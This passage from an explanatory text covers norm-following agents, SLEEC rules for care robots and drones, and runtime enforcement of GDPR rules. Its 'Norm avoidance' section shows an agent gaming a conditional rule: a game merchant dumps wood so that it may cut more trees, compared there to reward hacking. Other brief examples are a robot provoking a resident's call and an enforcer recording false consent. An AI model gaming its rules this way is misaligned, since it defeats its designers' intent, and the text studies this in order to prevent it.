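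Another approach is to rank compliance above reward. Neufeld's agent does this by comparing penalties first and scores second. Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on that agent but has several advisors, each representing a stakeholder, argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm and another can reinstate it. For example, an injured passenger might be a reason to set aside a ban on speeding, and an icy road a reason to bring it back. A symbolic reasoner settles the arguments, so the verdict can be inspected, and the agent learns from the result by trial and error. Writing the arguments by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

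### Norm avoidance

While developing this system, Alcaraz noticed that an agent may learn to bring about the exceptions that switch a norm off. The problem affects other norm-following agents too. He calls it norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designers wanted.

The merchant's tree rule shows how this could happen. The merchant may cut a tree only if it is carrying no wood, and the rule is there to protect the forest. In the actual game, the merchant loses points for unloading goods anywhere but the market. Suppose that dumping a piece of wood cost only 20 points, that cutting a tree earned 50 and selling the wood 100, and that the merchant passed three trees. Ignoring delays, its options would be:

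- Cut one tree and sell the wood: 50 + 100 = 150 points.
- Cut a tree, dump the wood, cut the second, dump again, cut the third and sell: 3 × 50 − 2 × 20 + 100 = 210 points.

The merchant is carrying no wood whenever it cuts down a tree, so the permission cancels every penalty. It cuts down all three trees without violating a norm. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because the reward that cancels it would rise by the same amount.

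In a related experiment in the 2022 Pac-Man study, Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that let Pac-Man eat more ghosts once it had eaten one. In 1,000 games, it violated the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Under the plain ban, where every ghost eaten is a violation, it ate about 43. A variant that allowed more ghosts only if they were the same colour led to 57 violations. The researchers concluded that the extra points had drawn the agent into situations where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. This is plausible, but a difference of 12 or 14 violations in 1,000 games could also be chance. They suggest withholding any reward that results from a violation. This would remove the incentive in their experiment, but it wouldn't stop the merchant, which commits no violation.

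Alcaraz compares several remedies in test settings that differ in three respects, and the merchant can illustrate each of them:

- Either the agent or something outside it defeats the norm. The merchant might dump its wood, or bandits might take it.
- The agent may or may not have a fully compliant path to its goal.
- The agent may have a second goal that leads it through a state where the norm no longer holds. A merchant that stops to sell its wood ends up carrying none, and may then cut another tree.

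The last of these shows why it would be too strict to bar the merchant from ever benefiting from an exception that it had brought about itself, since it could then cut no more trees after an honest sale. A better test is whether the agent would have done the same thing if the norm didn't exist. Without the tree rule, the merchant would still sell its wood, but it would have no reason to throw any away. One way to find out how the agent would behave without the norm is to train a second agent without it.

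Only constraints with exceptions or conditions create this opening. Under G (*cut* → ¬*has_wood*), whether cutting is a violation depends on what the merchant is carrying, which it can change. A shield for this formula would let the merchant fell all three trees, because the run satisfies the formula at every step. Under G ¬*cut*, cutting a tree is a violation whatever the merchant does beforehand.

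Many safety constraints also have conditions, but the condition usually describes the hazard itself. If a speed limit applies when a person is within a metre of a robot, a robot that moves away to go faster avoids the limit but also removes the danger. "Carrying no wood", by contrast, is only a stand-in for "has not cut many trees", and the merchant can make the first true without the second. Consent has the same weakness. If a robot may enter a bedroom when the resident calls, it could make a noise in the corridor until the resident calls out to ask what is going on.

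## Eliciting, checking and enforcing social, legal and ethical rules for robots

Neufeld and colleagues invented the merchant's norms themselves. Engineers who build a robot for a nursing home have to learn which norms it should follow from lawyers, carers and residents, who don't write temporal logic. Safety engineers turn people's demands into precise requirements by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent and working back to constraints. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, instead start from principles such as dignity and privacy and work down to rules.

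### Working back from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a widely used method of hazard analysis. For a robot that helps people put on a coat, the analysts first agree on a loss, such as an injury to the user, and on a hazard that can lead to it, such as the robot pulling on a trapped arm. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and ask when each command would cause the hazard. Pulling the sleeve becomes unsafe if the robot continues after the user's elbow has caught, so they set a constraint that the robot must stop pulling as soon as the force passes a set limit. Finally, they look for ways this could fail, such as a broken force sensor, and add constraints to cover them. Every constraint traces back to the injury, which everyone on the team agrees is a loss.

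British Standard 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, extends the terms "harm" and "hazard" beyond injury. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of ethical harm. BSI's description of the current edition, *BS 8611:2023* (2023), includes psychological, social and physical hazards among ethical hazards. Stahl notes in *Pflegeroboter*, a book on care robots, that developers are supposed to review the hazards with the people and animals that the robot might affect.

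*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the structured team exercises of safety engineering to an assistive robot. In a traditional HAZOP study, a team applies guide words such as "late" or "more" to a system's functions and imagines what each deviation would lead to. For a robot's small talk, "more" might prompt someone to ask whether a lonely user could come to depend on it. Menon and colleagues also want to identify harms to society, such as reduced cultural diversity.

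Other researchers borrow the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An ethics assurance argument has the same structure, but its main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones, such as claims about privacy or consent, until they can support each one with evidence. Townsend and colleagues suggest that a robot's written rules could be part of that evidence.

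These methods work less well when people disagree about whether something is harmful. Suppose a care robot speaks to a resident as if it were fond of her. Her son thinks this comforts her, and her daughter thinks it deceives her. Townsend and colleagues take the daughter's worry seriously, noting that transparency norms may rule out robots that imitate care. A team can still list the deception as a hazard, but it can't agree on the severity, because the son would put it at zero. Nor can the team tell when it has done enough to address the hazard. Engineers who disagree about the trapped elbow can measure the force, but the son and daughter may already agree on every fact about the robot. Similarly, a reader of an ethics assurance argument can accept all the evidence and still reject the main claim. It is still useful to search systematically for hazards and record who accepted which judgement,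 but the analysis no longer shows that its constraints are the right ones.

### Working down from principles

Townsend and colleagues, who include lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, call the results of their process SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The process has five stages:

1. List the principles that matter where the robot will work. Townsend and colleagues begin with seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and non-maleficence (not doing harm), and add principles from law, professional codes and local culture.
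2. Find something concrete to stand in for each principle, such as consent for autonomy, and match it to what the robot can do. Each match suggests a preliminary rule.
3. Ask the people concerned what could go wrong if the robot followed each rule.
4. Identify conflicts between principles and decide which one matters more in this setting.
5. Write exceptions that settle the conflicts, record how the new rule affects each principle, and return to stage 3 until nobody raises a new concern.

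The much-used rule about a care robot and the curtains came from this process. The preliminary rule was to open the curtains when the user asks, which respects autonomy. The group then added an exception to protect privacy, because neighbours might see the user undressed. But a refusal could badly upset some users, so a further exception lets the robot open the curtains for a user who is highly distressed, which sacrifices privacy to avoid psychological harm.

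Stage 3 is close to hazard analysis, since participants look for ways a rule could harm someone, but they don't have to agree on a list of losses first. They can discuss a particular rule in a particular room, where agreement may be easier.

Sometimes the participants still won't agree. Townsend and colleagues don't rank their principles, and leave participants to judge which matters more in each case. They recommend openly identifying any disagreement that can't be resolved and adopting a policy for how to proceed. They argue that the consultation makes the resulting rules legitimate, but that depends heavily on who takes part. The paper offers a worked example as a proof of concept rather than a trial with residents and carers.

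The process also has no natural end, because rules about people are open-textured and the participants can always think of another exception. Townsend and colleagues accept this and advise stopping when further refinement no longer adds confidence. One of their own examples still has a gap. The robot must close the curtains while dressing someone, unless they are on the third floor or higher, which would leave a user on the fourth floor exposed to anyone in a tall building opposite.

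### What "unless" means

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, developed a language in which experts can write such rules without learning logic. A rule has a trigger, a required response and a list of "unless" clauses. In their version, the curtain rule looks like this:

- Trigger: the user asks the robot to open the curtains.
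- Response: open them within 60 seconds.
- Unless the user is underdressed: refuse within 30 seconds.
- Unless the user's distress is above "medium": open them within 60 seconds.

Triggers and responses are events, which happen at a particular moment. "Underdressed" and "distress" are measures, values that the robot can look up at any time. The language takes these values as given. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest that a robot might infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, but someone has to decide which combination counts as distress above medium.

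An "unless" clause can also omit the response, which lifts the duty. For example, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when it starts filming, or fly home instead if a person is nearby. If the temperature is above 35°C, which suggests a fire, the drone doesn't have to do either.

The order of the clauses sets their priority, but researchers have formalised this in two ways. For Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last clause whose condition is true decides what the robot must do. De Sanctis and colleagues' rehabilitation robot uses the translation of "unless" rules into classical logic from Troquard and colleagues' *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023). In that translation, a clause counts only if the conditions of all the earlier clauses are also true.

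For the curtain rule, the two readings give the same results, so it's easy to miss the difference. It matters for one of the rehabilitation robot's rules, which concerns diabetes patients who aren't ready at mealtime. The robot reminds the patient to eat, unless the patient is asleep, in which case it wakes them gently. If they are in the dream stage of sleep (REM), it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. If they are at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse. For a patient who is at risk, the readings give:

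| Patient at risk of hypoglycaemia | Last true clause decides | Earlier conditions must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| In REM sleep | Alert the nurse | Alert the nurse |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Alert the nurse | Wake the patient gently |
| Awake | Alert the nurse | Remind the patient to eat |

The robot's software uses the second reading. De Sanctis and colleagues say the last clause takes priority over the others, and a nurse reading the rule would probably expect an alert in all three cases. The robot also monitors glucose through a smartwatch and can call staff on its own, which may cover the gap. But the rule itself doesn't do what it seems to do, and nobody would discover this by reading the English version.

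### Giving rules a timed meaning

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate the rules into tock-CSP so that a machine can check them. This notation describes a system as a set of processes that take part in events. An event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time, which is one second in their tool.

Suppose the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds if the camera starts while a person is nearby. The process for this rule waits for the camera to start, then immediately reads the measure *personNearby*. If nobody is nearby, it goes back to waiting. If someone is, it allows at most two tocks before the alarm sounds. The rule's writer can add an "otherwise" clause, such as flying home, which applies if the alarm hasn't sounded in time. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation. As in LTL, the drawback is that a drone that misses the deadline and flies home satisfies the rule just as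 well as one that sounds the alarm.

A prohibition in the SLEEC language blocks an event for a stated time. For instance, the drone must not fly home for five minutes after sounding the alarm, because the noise would bother any operators there. Every prohibition needs a time limit, since an unlimited one would permanently disable the capability. Experts who tried the language noted this as a constraint. The most familiar kind of safety constraint, such as "never strike the patient", therefore doesn't fit the language as it stands, so SLEEC rules have to work alongside ordinary safety requirements.

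### Finding conflicts, redundancies and gaps

To find conflicts, the tool runs the processes of two rules that share an event in parallel, so that a shared event can happen only when both rules allow it. The rules conflict if the combined process can reach a state where nothing more can happen or only time can pass.

For example, one rule requires the drone to fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25°C. This conflicts with the ban on flying home for five minutes after an alarm. The model checker produced a run in which the battery became critical at 20°C and the alarm sounded 13 seconds later. The drone then had 47 seconds left to fly home but was banned from doing so for five minutes. Both rules are reasonable, and an expert reading them separately would be unlikely to notice the conflict.

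A rule is redundant if another rule already forbids everything it forbids. If the drone must sound the alarm within two seconds, a second rule requiring the alarm without a deadline adds nothing. Redundant rules do no direct harm, but they make a rule set harder to maintain, because someone who changes one rule may forget the other.

Checking rules in pairs keeps each analysis small but can miss a conflict that arises only among three or more rules. Kolyakov and colleagues' *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) checks the whole set of rules together. The tool builds on Feng and colleagues' *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), which translates the rules into first-order logic and proves that the resulting formula has a solution exactly when some run obeys all the rules. A solver program can then search for such a run.

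*LEGOS-SLEEC* also looks for two problems that a consistent rule set can have. The rules may be too restrictive, so that the robot can't do its job without breaking one, or insufficient, so that it can obey them all and still do something unacceptable. Testing for these problems requires people to write down examples of behaviour that the rules should allow and behaviour that they should block, which *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) calls "purposes" and "concerns". A concern plays much the same role as a hazard in STPA, so the two approaches partly overlap. Experts can work down from principles to rules and then check whether the rules prevent the outcomes they fear.

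All these checks can become slow. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Real rule sets so far have usually had only tens of rules.

### A firefighting drone and a dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested their language and tools with five experts whose fields included law, ethics, psychology and engineering. The experts wrote rules for a firefighting drone and for a robot that helps people dress, and could imagine capabilities that the designs didn't have. The researchers added four sample rules for the drone and seven for the dressing robot.

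| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repairs | 9 | 16 |
| Rules the researchers checked the design against | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts confirmed that every conflict and redundancy was real, but many had mundane causes. The drone had few capabilities, so several experts wrote almost the same rule, and the dressing robot's conflicts came mainly from experts using different names for the same thing. These counts may reflect people working separately more than deep disagreements between law and ethics. The experts usually solved the problems by deleting a rule or agreeing on a name.

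The last two rows concern the robots' designs. Engineers draw the control software as a state machine in the RoboChart notation, and a tool translates the drawing into tock-CSP. A model checker then tests whether every run of the design complies with the rule, ignoring events that don't appear in the rule. The researchers could check only two of the drone's nine remaining rules because the others concern capabilities the design lacks.

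The drone broke a rule for when its battery is critical. It should normally fly home, but if a person is nearby and the temperature is very high, it should sound the alarm instead. As designed, the drone flew home without checking again whether anyone was there, so the researchers concluded that the design had to change.

For the dressing robot, a rule conflicted with an engineering requirement. If the user abandons dressing, the robot has to allow two minutes for them to agree to another try before it calls support. An engineer had separately required that support be reached within one minute if the user falls and has agreed to such calls. The model checker found a run in which the user falls and then abandons dressing, so the rule prevents the robot from calling support in time. A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict, and the researchers relaxed it.

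This resolution was strange because it delays help for someone who has fallen in order to keep a pause that makes sense only for someone who hasn't. Adding an exception for falls to the dressing rule would have removed the conflict without delaying help. The tool can show that two requirements are incompatible, but it has no information about which one should take priority.

The checks were acceptably fast for work done before deployment. With the original deadlines, checking the largest set (21 rules) for conflicts and redundancies took under 40 minutes. Longer deadlines slowed the tool down sharply because it models every second separately. With all deadlines multiplied by eight, the redundancy check for the same set didn't finish within six hours. Checking the dressing robot's design took about 14 minutes.

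### Social rules in a tool for safety requirements

Engineers have used FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, for safety-critical systems in aviation, healthcare and space exploration. They write requirements in restricted English, and FRET translates these into a version of LTL with time limits. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) extended the tool to accept SLEEC rules in the same project as ordinary requirements, after requests from industry and project partners who build safety-critical systems with agents.

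A rule with two "unless" clauses translates into three requirements: one for when the first exception doesn't apply, one for when the first applies but the second doesn't, and one for when both apply. As with the rehabilitation robot, a clause counts only if all the earlier conditions are true.

FRET can then check whether the requirements are realisable, meaning that some system could satisfy them whatever happens around it. This is a stronger condition than consistency. In Mirani and colleagues' example, a nursing home forbids its robot to open windows when the temperature is below freezing, while a SLEEC rule requires the robot to open the window when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed. The two requirements are consistent, because the robot can satisfy both on a warm day, but they aren't realisable, because a dressed resident may ask on a freezing day and the robot controls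 neither the resident nor the weather. The shield for the hot-water tank had to meet the same condition.

Mirani and colleagues repair the rule by applying the duty only when it isn't freezing. The requirements are then realisable, and FRET generates 13 test cases from them. Each test is a short run that either satisfies or violates a requirement, so engineers can try it on the finished robot. However, the repaired rule doesn't require the robot to explain a refusal, so a resident who asks on a freezing day may get no response at all. The realisability check can't detect that this requirement is missing.

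The extension shows that a tool for safety requirements can handle at least some social rules with little change. The extension doesn't yet support "otherwise" clauses, so it can't express what a robot should do after missing a deadline. It also lacks the checks for redundant and insufficient rules.

### Enforcing the rules on a rehabilitation robot

Checking a design is of limited use if the robot learns or someone changes the rules later. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore enforce SLEEC rules while the robot runs. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, has nine rules for a humanoid robot that guides diabetes patients through exercises and meals. One rule governs who may see a patient's medical data. Another covers what the robot does if a patient who cares about privacy wants to train in a room that's too warm to close the door.

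The system follows a standard control loop for software that adapts itself, with four steps that share a store of knowledge:

1. Monitor: turn sensor readings into the conditions that the rules use. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. Analyse: run the current conditions through an executable model of the rules.
3. Plan: output the obligations that now apply, such as alerting a nurse.
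4. Execute: translate the obligations into tasks and pass them to the robot's own software, which carries them out ahead of anything it had planned.

Unlike a shield, SLEEC@run.time mainly adds actions that the rules require. Because the rules are in a separate file, a nursing home could change them without anyone rewriting the robot's software or switching the robot off. De Sanctis and colleagues describe the same approach for firefighting drones in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026).

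The researchers ran 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the system produced the expected obligations every time. They supplied the conditions directly rather than through the robot's sensors, and worked out the expected answers from the same formal reading of the rules. The tests therefore show that the software implements this reading correctly, but not that the robot can recognise distress, and they couldn't have revealed the problem with the mealtime rule.

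The system took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and 104 at most, to produce an obligation after conditions changed. Running the rules accounted for only 1.7 milliseconds. The enforcer's own processing took more than half of the total, mainly, the researchers think, to update its stored knowledge and set up calls to the program that runs the rules. A tenth of a second is negligible when the robot is deciding whether to encourage someone, but it would matter for preventing collisions, because an arm moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres in that time. The time needed to run the rules grows roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. In tests with about 300 clauses, it reached roughly 300 milliseconds, but the largest published rule set that the researchers considered, for a self-driving car, has only about 60 clauses.

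The researchers demonstrated only one rule, about exercise, on the humanoid robot itself. That prototype can't yet enforce time limits. This is a significant gap because, without a time limit, an observer can't check whether the robot has met a duty such as waking a patient or else alerting a nurse.

### What the experts reviewed

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, who found the rules generally clear and correct. The experts proposed a new rule for patients who complain of being tired, and improved the rule about the open door. The most interesting disagreement was about the rule that the robot must not share medical data without the patient's consent. One expert regarded this as a legal requirement that has little to do with promoting autonomy, while two others thought it protected autonomy. The researchers adopted the first view in their documentation. Nobody questioned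 the rule itself, so the experts agreed on what the robot should do even though they disagreed about the principle behind it. This supports the decision to discuss particular rules instead of settling the principles first.

However, all four experts were academics in computing who had published on SLEEC rules. No patient, nurse or lawyer took part in the interviews. The experts were better placed to judge whether the rules were well formed than whether a patient would want a robot to wake them for lunch. British Standard 8611 calls for a review by the people affected, a part of safety practice that extends to social norms without technical difficulty.

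### Leaving emergencies to the ordinary software

The exercise rule shows how De Sanctis and colleagues separate safety from other norms. If the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue. Only the last clause deals with physical problems. If the exercise causes any, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

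The researchers chose this order so that the robot doesn't stop a session when a patient is merely unmotivated. They acknowledge that the order doesn't suit severe physical problems, and leave those to the robot's ordinary mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules. Under their reading of "unless", the last clause doesn't apply to a patient who completes every repetition and then develops chest pain, so the rule still requires the robot to show the next exercise.

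In the experiments, the enforcement software ran on a separate computer and communicated with the robot over WiFi. Engineers wouldn't want an emergency response to depend on that connection. Keeping the emergency response separate from the enforcement software also lets them certify it by established methods while other people revise the social rules.

The enforcer can still interfere with the mission logic, because the robot's software carries out the enforcer's tasks ahead of those it had already planned. If the mission logic has called for help and suspended the session, an obligation to show the next exercise could disrupt that response. The designers need to make sure that an emergency response takes priority over the enforcer, and to check how the enforcer and mission logic work together as carefully as they check the rules. The dressing robot had a similar problem, where a sensible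 social rule blocked a call for help.

### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving that software meets its specification was the amount of expert work required. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would change this because they can write proofs, and their errors do little damage. A small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof, so the model just has to try again.

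Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), an article by the news outlet РБК-Украина, the proofs cover 239 entry points into these libraries and apply directly to compiled machine code. Claude also found and repaired bugs that years of testing had missed. The guarantees hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions.

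If proofs took little effort to produce, they would remove several of the limits described above. Getir Yaman and colleagues already suggest theorem proving for designs that are too large for their model checker. Proofs about machine code could also cover the robot's control software itself, whereas a model checker covers only a diagram of it. If a nursing home changed a rule, engineers could have the proofs redone instead of relying on the old ones.

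The libraries, however, already had tests that feed a program large numbers of inputs to see whether it fails, and Claude derived the specifications from those tests. Everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash or write to the wrong part of memory, and this requirement is much the same for every library. There are no comparable tests for when a resident counts as distressed or has given consent. A proof can establish that the robot opens the curtains whenever measured distress is above medium, but not that the measure is right.

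A rule can also be wrong in a way that no proof of compliance will reveal. One of the dressing robot's rules, as Getir Yaman and colleagues print it, requires the robot to call support within a minute if the user falls, unless the user hasn't agreed to such calls, unless there is an emergency. They explain that the robot needs the user's agreement only when there is no emergency. But in their rule language, an "unless" clause with no response attached cancels the duty, and the emergency clause has none. Taken literally, the rule doesn't require the robot to call anyone in an emergency. The model checker confirmed that the design satisfied this rule, and a machine-written proof would have done the same.

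The test for insufficient rules could catch this mistake if someone wrote down the concern that a user falls in an emergency and nobody comes. The solver would then find that the rule allows this. Language models can help by suggesting concerns that the experts haven't thought of, but the people who will live and work with the robot should still decide whether the rules ought to block them.

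## Which norms a runtime monitor can enforce

Most of the rehabilitation robot's rules require it to do something, such as alert a nurse, and SLEEC@run.time applies them by adding tasks to the robot's list. A simpler kind of monitor can only watch a system's steps and stop the system just before one that would break a rule. Firewalls and many security checks in operating systems work this way. In 2000, Schneider proved a limit on what such monitors can enforce. Later researchers have studied monitors that can also hold actions back or take actions themselves.

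### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider derives three conditions that a policy must meet before a halting monitor can enforce it:

- The policy must judge each run on its own, because the monitor sees only the run in progress.
- A violation must be permanent. The monitor can't let one pass in the hope that the system will make up for it, because the system might stop first.
- Every run that breaks the policy must have broken it after finitely many steps. Otherwise there is no moment at which the monitor should halt the system.

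Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt its target can enforce nothing else. Schneider also describes how to build such a monitor. Suppose a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the "file read" state, which has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message.

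Governatori's fictional privacy act does not meet the condition that violations be permanent, since a firm that illegally collects personal data can make up for it by destroying the data unread. A halting monitor could still enforce a stricter rule that forbids the collection outright. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but it may stop some of the runs that the looser one allows, or in the extreme case all of them.

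### When the clock completes the violation

A halting monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a resource that several users share. The requirement that nobody waits forever is a liveness property, and adding a deadline in seconds turns it into a safety property. A halting monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing for the waiting user after the program stops. The monitor could enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

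The rule that a robot must call a nurse within two minutes of a fall has the same problem. Suppose 119 seconds have passed without a call. The robot may miss the deadline if the monitor lets it continue, and will certainly miss it if the monitor halts it.

Another of Schneider's examples is a policy that, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the purchase. A monitor can block everything else the seller tries to do, but a seller who stops working also complies. Likewise, a monitor could prevent a robot from doing anything after a fall except calling the nurse, but a robot that froze would also comply.

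In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) turn this observation into a general test. They separate the actions that a monitor controls from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a policy by halting the system only if it controls the action that completes each violation. One of their policies forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. Another requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the run still complies, so the monitor has no reason to stop the system. But the next event may be a fourth tick, which violates the policy and which the monitor can't prevent.

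The test gives these results for a care robot:

| Rule | What completes the violation | Can halting prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enter a bedroom uninvited | The robot enters | Yes |
| Do not repeat an offer of help within ten minutes of a refusal | The robot repeats the offer | Yes |
| Call a nurse within two minutes of a fall | The clock reaches two minutes | No |
| Do not be in the room while a resident undresses | The resident starts to undress | No |

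The rule about undressing is a prohibition without a deadline, yet the robot can break it by standing still. An engineer could instead require the robot to leave within ten seconds, but that is a duty to act, which a monitor can't enforce by halting the robot.

### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies more powerful monitors called edit automata. An edit automaton intercepts every action before it takes effect and can suppress it or insert an action on the program's behalf.

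A monitor with these powers can suppress a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had succeeded. If the series turns out to be legal, the monitor inserts all the suppressed actions; otherwise, they never take effect. Databases also use this technique for transactions.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties by suppressing actions and releasing them each time the run so far complies. A policy is an infinite renewal property if an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. In a compliant infinite run, the releases therefore continue indefinitely, and every action eventually takes effect. If the run violates the policy, the releases stop at some point, so the output ends at the last compliant point. The proof assumes that an algorithm can tell whether a finite run complies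 and that doing nothing counts as compliance.

The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties. For example, a policy might require any program that takes an action to eventually write an audit entry. The only partial runs that comply are the empty one and those that already contain the entry, so the monitor holds back all of the program's actions until the program writes the entry.

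The policy that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is outside the class if there are several resources. Suppose a robot unlocks medicine cabinets and must eventually lock each one again. It unlocks cabinets 1 and 2, locks 1, unlocks 3, locks 2, unlocks 4, locks 3, and so on forever. The run complies because the robot eventually locks every cabinet. But at least one cabinet is always unlocked after the start, so only the empty beginning of the run complies, and the monitor would never release anything. With only one cabinet, the policy is in the class, because the robot must lock the cabinet before unlocking it again.

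Holding an event back until a duty is performed doesn't force the agent to perform that duty. If the program never writes the audit entry, the monitor lets nothing through, which still complies with the policy. The technique can't work for the nurse rule, because no monitor can hold back a fall until the robot has called for help.

This method also requires actions that the monitor can postpone without the program noticing. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A program that waits for a reply needs the message to have been sent, and the monitor can't recall it afterwards. Most of a robot's physical actions are like this. If the monitor postpones unlocking a cabinet and the robot registers it as unlocked, the robot will reach for pills behind a locked door. The monitor also can't insert some actions, such as those that need a secret key it doesn't have.

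### Observing, suppressing and causing

Newer enforcers start from a list of what they can actually do to a system. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, define three capabilities:

- An event is observable if the system reports it to the enforcer.
- An event is suppressable if the enforcer can prevent it, for instance because the system always asks for permission first.
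- An event is causable if the system gives the enforcer a way to trigger it.

In the nursing home, a fall is only observable, entering a bedroom is suppressable, and calling a nurse is causable if the enforcer can use the phone system. The enforcer can therefore guarantee that the robot calls a nurse within two minutes, but it cannot guarantee that the nurse comes, because the nurse's arrival is not causable.

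These enforcers use metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which extends LTL with time limits, such as "within 30 days", and with formulas that can refer to every user or every item of data. No algorithm can decide for every MFOTL formula whether it is enforceable. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) proves that, for a large class of safety properties, a policy is enforceable exactly when it is equivalent to one written in a simpler, restricted form. In that form, every violation must include either an act that the enforcer can suppress or the omission of an act that it can cause. The nurse rule meets this condition because every violation includes a missing call. The rule about undressing fails it if the enforcer can observe but not control the resident and the robot's location.

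Deciding which capabilities to give an enforcer is partly a moral choice. Suppose an application may use personal data only with the user's consent. An enforcer could satisfy the formula for this rule by blocking the use, or by recording consent that the user never gave. Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, point out that recording false consent would defeat the principle of free consent, so engineers must never make consent a causable event. The formula doesn't rule out false consent, and the robot that makes a noise in the corridor until a resident calls out exploits the same weakness.

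The capabilities must also match the real system. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in its code, and that a monitor has to cover them all. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues (2025) call the work of connecting abstract events to concrete actions "instrumentation" and leave developers responsible for getting it right. If a robot has a second way to open a door that it doesn't report, the proof that it never enters uninvited doesn't hold for the real robot.

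### A request for deletion, step by step

The main application of this work is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 17 gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data. The organisation must act "without undue delay" and within one month at the latest. In LTL with a time limit, the rule is roughly:

G (*request* → F≤30 days *erase*)

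Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2023), in *Enforcing the GDPR*, built a system that enforces this rule and several others in web applications. They assign these capabilities:

| Event | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|
| A user gives or withdraws consent | Observe |
| A user asks for erasure | Observe |
| The application shares data with another organisation | Observe |
| The application uses data for some purpose | Observe and suppress |
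| The application erases data | Observe and cause |
| The application notifies another organisation of an erasure | Observe and cause |

Suppose Alice has typed her phone number into an application and later wants it gone:

1. When she enters the number, the system attaches a unique identifier to it, say 17. Anything the application computes from the number carries the same identifier.
2. Alice asks for erasure on a privacy dashboard, which reports the request to the enforcer.
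3. The enforcer checks whether anyone asked for an erasure at least *i* days ago that the application still hasn't carried out. Engineers can set *i* to anything from 0 to 30.
4. If so, the enforcer orders the application to erase item 17. A function finds every table, row and field with that identifier, and deletes it or resets it to a default value.
5. If the application has shared the number with another organisation, the erasure triggers a further rule, and the enforcer orders a notification.

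With *i* = 0 the enforcer acts as soon as Alice asks, which Hublet and colleagues think may be closest to the spirit of "without undue delay". Choosing 0 also has a practical advantage, because their enforcer reacts only when it receives an event. If *i* is 30 and nothing happens in the application between day 29 and day 32, the enforcer orders the erasure two days late. Such a gap is unlikely on a busy website, but an enforcer in a nursing home may well receive no events for two minutes after a fall.

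Proactive enforcers solve this problem by acting on their own as time passes. They can trigger the deletion or the call just before the deadline. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents one for MFOTL. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) describes its successor, EnfGuard, which supports a richer language and was fast enough for real-time use in six benchmarks with real and synthetic policies.

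Waiting until the last second to order an action suits actions that take almost no time. If the robot had to drive to the nurses' station, the order would come too late. The enforcer would need a model of how long the drive takes, like the model a shield has of its water tank, or an engineer would have to set an earlier deadline.

### Writing the law down correctly

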